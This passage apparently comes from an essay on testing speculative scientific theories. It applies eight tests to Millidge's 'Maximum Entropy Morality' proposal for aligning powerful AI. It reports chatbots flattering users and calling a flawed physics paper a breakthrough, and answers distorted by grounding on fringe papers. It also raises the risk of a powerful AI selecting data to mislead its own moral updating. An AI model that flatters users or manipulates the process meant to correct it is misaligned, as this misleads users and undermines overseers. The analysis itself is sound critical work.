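2. State a specific, quantitative hypothesis, publish what it predicts, and run an experiment that could prove it wrong.
3. Write the shortest and plainest version possible, with links to the data, and politely ask other people for criticism.

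Some evidence supports insisting on a fresh session. In *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026), researchers based a chatbot's answers on ten fringe papers about gravitational waves, and experts marked the results out of ten. When asked whether the waves exist, the standard ChatGPT 5.1 got 7 and 9 from two markers. The fringe version, which denied that the waves are ripples in spacetime, got 1 and 0. The material a model is given can evidently change its answers about physics, and a long conversation about a user's own theory may do the same.

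A fresh session is not enough. In *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025), the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim discusses a published paper whose main idea came from GPT-5. The paper offers a criterion for whether nonlinear changes to quantum theory are compatible with relativity. Oppenheim argues that the criterion actually detects non-local changes, in which distant places affect each other directly, and has nothing to do with nonlinearity. Gemini 3.0 called the paper a breakthrough until he pointed out earlier work. GPT-5.1 flagged that the paper contributed nothing new, but none of the models he tried flagged that the criterion addressed the wrong question. Steve Hsu, who wrote the paper, replied that the criterion does exclude one of the nonlinear models under discussion, and so may be more powerful than Oppenheim thinks.

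The commenter Charlie Steiner objected to eggsyntax's second step because scientists often work without a precise hypothesis or an experiment of their own, for instance when they explain existing results or build equipment. Steiner would instead ask whether the author knows the state of the art and has done the hard work of making the idea useful to other scientists. eggsyntax largely agreed, but feared that readers who had been fooled would seize on any exception. Each is right about a different stage of the work. An author can explore an idea without first registering a prediction, as Hopfield did when he wrote down an energy function, but needs the experiment once they want others to believe the idea.

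Correct algebra is becoming a less useful signal of competence. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could solve nearly 90 per cent of a set of unpublished physics problems that take leading researchers about a day each. A theory can now have flawless calculations and still rest on poorly chosen premises. In November 2026 a Stanford physicist published a proposed quantum theory of gravity, crediting the same model. *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* (Oppenheim, 2026) calls its author a serious physicist but finds that the paper sidesteps some of the old problems with its approach and assumes away or omits the rest.

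Other filters address only part of the problem. CERN Courier (2026) reports that the preprint server arXiv now suspends authors for a year if their papers contain unchecked chatbot output, such as references to nonexistent papers. A decorative analogy with genuine references would pass. 4 gravitons' *Showing Me Your Amateur Breakthrough Is Evidence That It’s Wrong* (2026), by a former physicist who is now a science journalist, proposes a social check. Someone who has read the papers in a field knows which few people could evaluate a new idea, so sending it to the wrong person suggests that the sender hasn't read them. This check is harsh on beginners, but it is easy to try on oneself.

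The eight tests also make better prompts for a language model than asking whether a theory is valid, since a model's approval may be flattery. If the user instead asks it to derive the opposite conclusion by changing only the freely chosen terms, the user can check each line of the derivation.

### A fresh case: Maximum Entropy Morality

In August 2026 Beren Millidge, who had earlier co-written a critique of the free energy principle, proposed "Maximum Entropy Morality" as a target for aligning very powerful AI. Millidge doubts that anyone can write down a final account of the good in time, and thinks an AI that simply obeys particular people would concentrate power dangerously. Millidge wants the AI instead to protect the conditions under which moral thinking can continue. It would spread its confidence over many moral theories and adjust that spread as evidence comes in. Fixed constraints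 would rule out irreversible changes and domination by a single agent, and guarantee minimum rights and welfare for everyone who counts morally today.

Entropy enters through the rule for revising beliefs. If qᵢ is the current probability of moral theory i, the AI chooses the new probabilities pᵢ that satisfy the evidence and make

D = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

as small as possible. In other words, it changes its mind no more than the evidence requires. Suppose theories A, B and C have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and new arguments show that A and B together deserve 0.9 instead of 0.8. The rule gives 0.5625, 0.3375 and 0.1, which keeps the ratio of A to B at 5 to 3.

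The proposal does poorly on test 1 so far. Millidge leaves open what the probabilities range over, and counts preferences, suffering and thought experiments all as moral data. Bayesian updating requires knowing how probable a given thought experiment's verdict would be if utilitarianism were true, and nobody can say. The proposal doesn't meet test 2 either, because ordinary Bayesian methods assume that no one is selecting the data to mislead, and a powerful AI could do so. Millidge recognises the danger and suggests independent validators and a public record of every update, but no one has designed these yet.

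For Test 3, which is more revealing, we can run the same rule on an AI that starts out 99.9 per cent certain of one theory. Without new evidence, the smallest change is no change, so the AI stays 99.9 per cent certain. If it starts at 100 per cent, as Millidge points out, no evidence of this kind can change its view. The rule preserves dogmatism as well as doubt, so the pluralism comes from the broad starting distribution, which the designer has to choose.

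That choice also causes trouble on test 5. If utilitarianism and Kantian ethics are equally probable, each gets a half. If utilitarianism is then split into a version that counts total happiness and one that counts average happiness, each of the three theories gets a third, so utilitarianism gets two thirds. Maximum entropy alone does not determine how to count theories. Millidge suggests discounting theories that resemble each other and starting from our present moral beliefs. Both repairs are sensible, but each needs a judgement from outside the formalism.

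A broad distribution does not even guarantee pluralism in what the AI does. Suppose it gives theory A 60 per cent and theory B 40 per cent. A values only project X, B values only project Y, and value is proportional to resources. If a share x of all resources goes to X, the expected value is

0.6x + 0.4(1 − x),

which is greatest at x = 1. The AI is quite unsure about morality and still gives everything to X. Millidge also suggests maximising the expected logarithm of value, mainly to make the AI more cautious about losses. The quantity is then 0.6 log x + 0.4 log(1 − x), which is greatest at x = 0.6, so B's project receives 40 per cent. The logarithm protects the minority view here, and the entropy has no part in it.

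The proposal passes test 6 because philosophers who study moral uncertainty already weigh theories by how likely they seem, without using physics. Millidge similarly describes the approach as Bayesian inference applied to morality. For that reason little is lost on test 4, where the advice in plain words is to avoid more moral certainty than the evidence supports, keep mistakes reversible and let people with different values live side by side. On test 7, the proposal makes no numerical prediction yet.

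Millidge's account does better than most of its predecessors on test 8. The update rule would work just as well if someone replaced the guarantee of rights with its opposite, so the values are assumptions. But Millidge is more careful than Ostwald and Edgeworth were, because he states openly that the constraints contain moral commitments and denies that entropy is good in itself.

Entropy therefore adds little to the argument beyond giving a definite answer when moral evidence arrives as a constraint on probabilities or averages. In the example with three theories, scaling A and B up together gives the same answer, and for an ordinary observation the rule reduces to Bayes' theorem. The constraints and the mechanisms for correcting errors matter far more, and researchers could study them separately. For instance, they could simulate societies in which some participants try to capture the update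 process, and measure how often each set of safeguards allows a bad change to be reversed.
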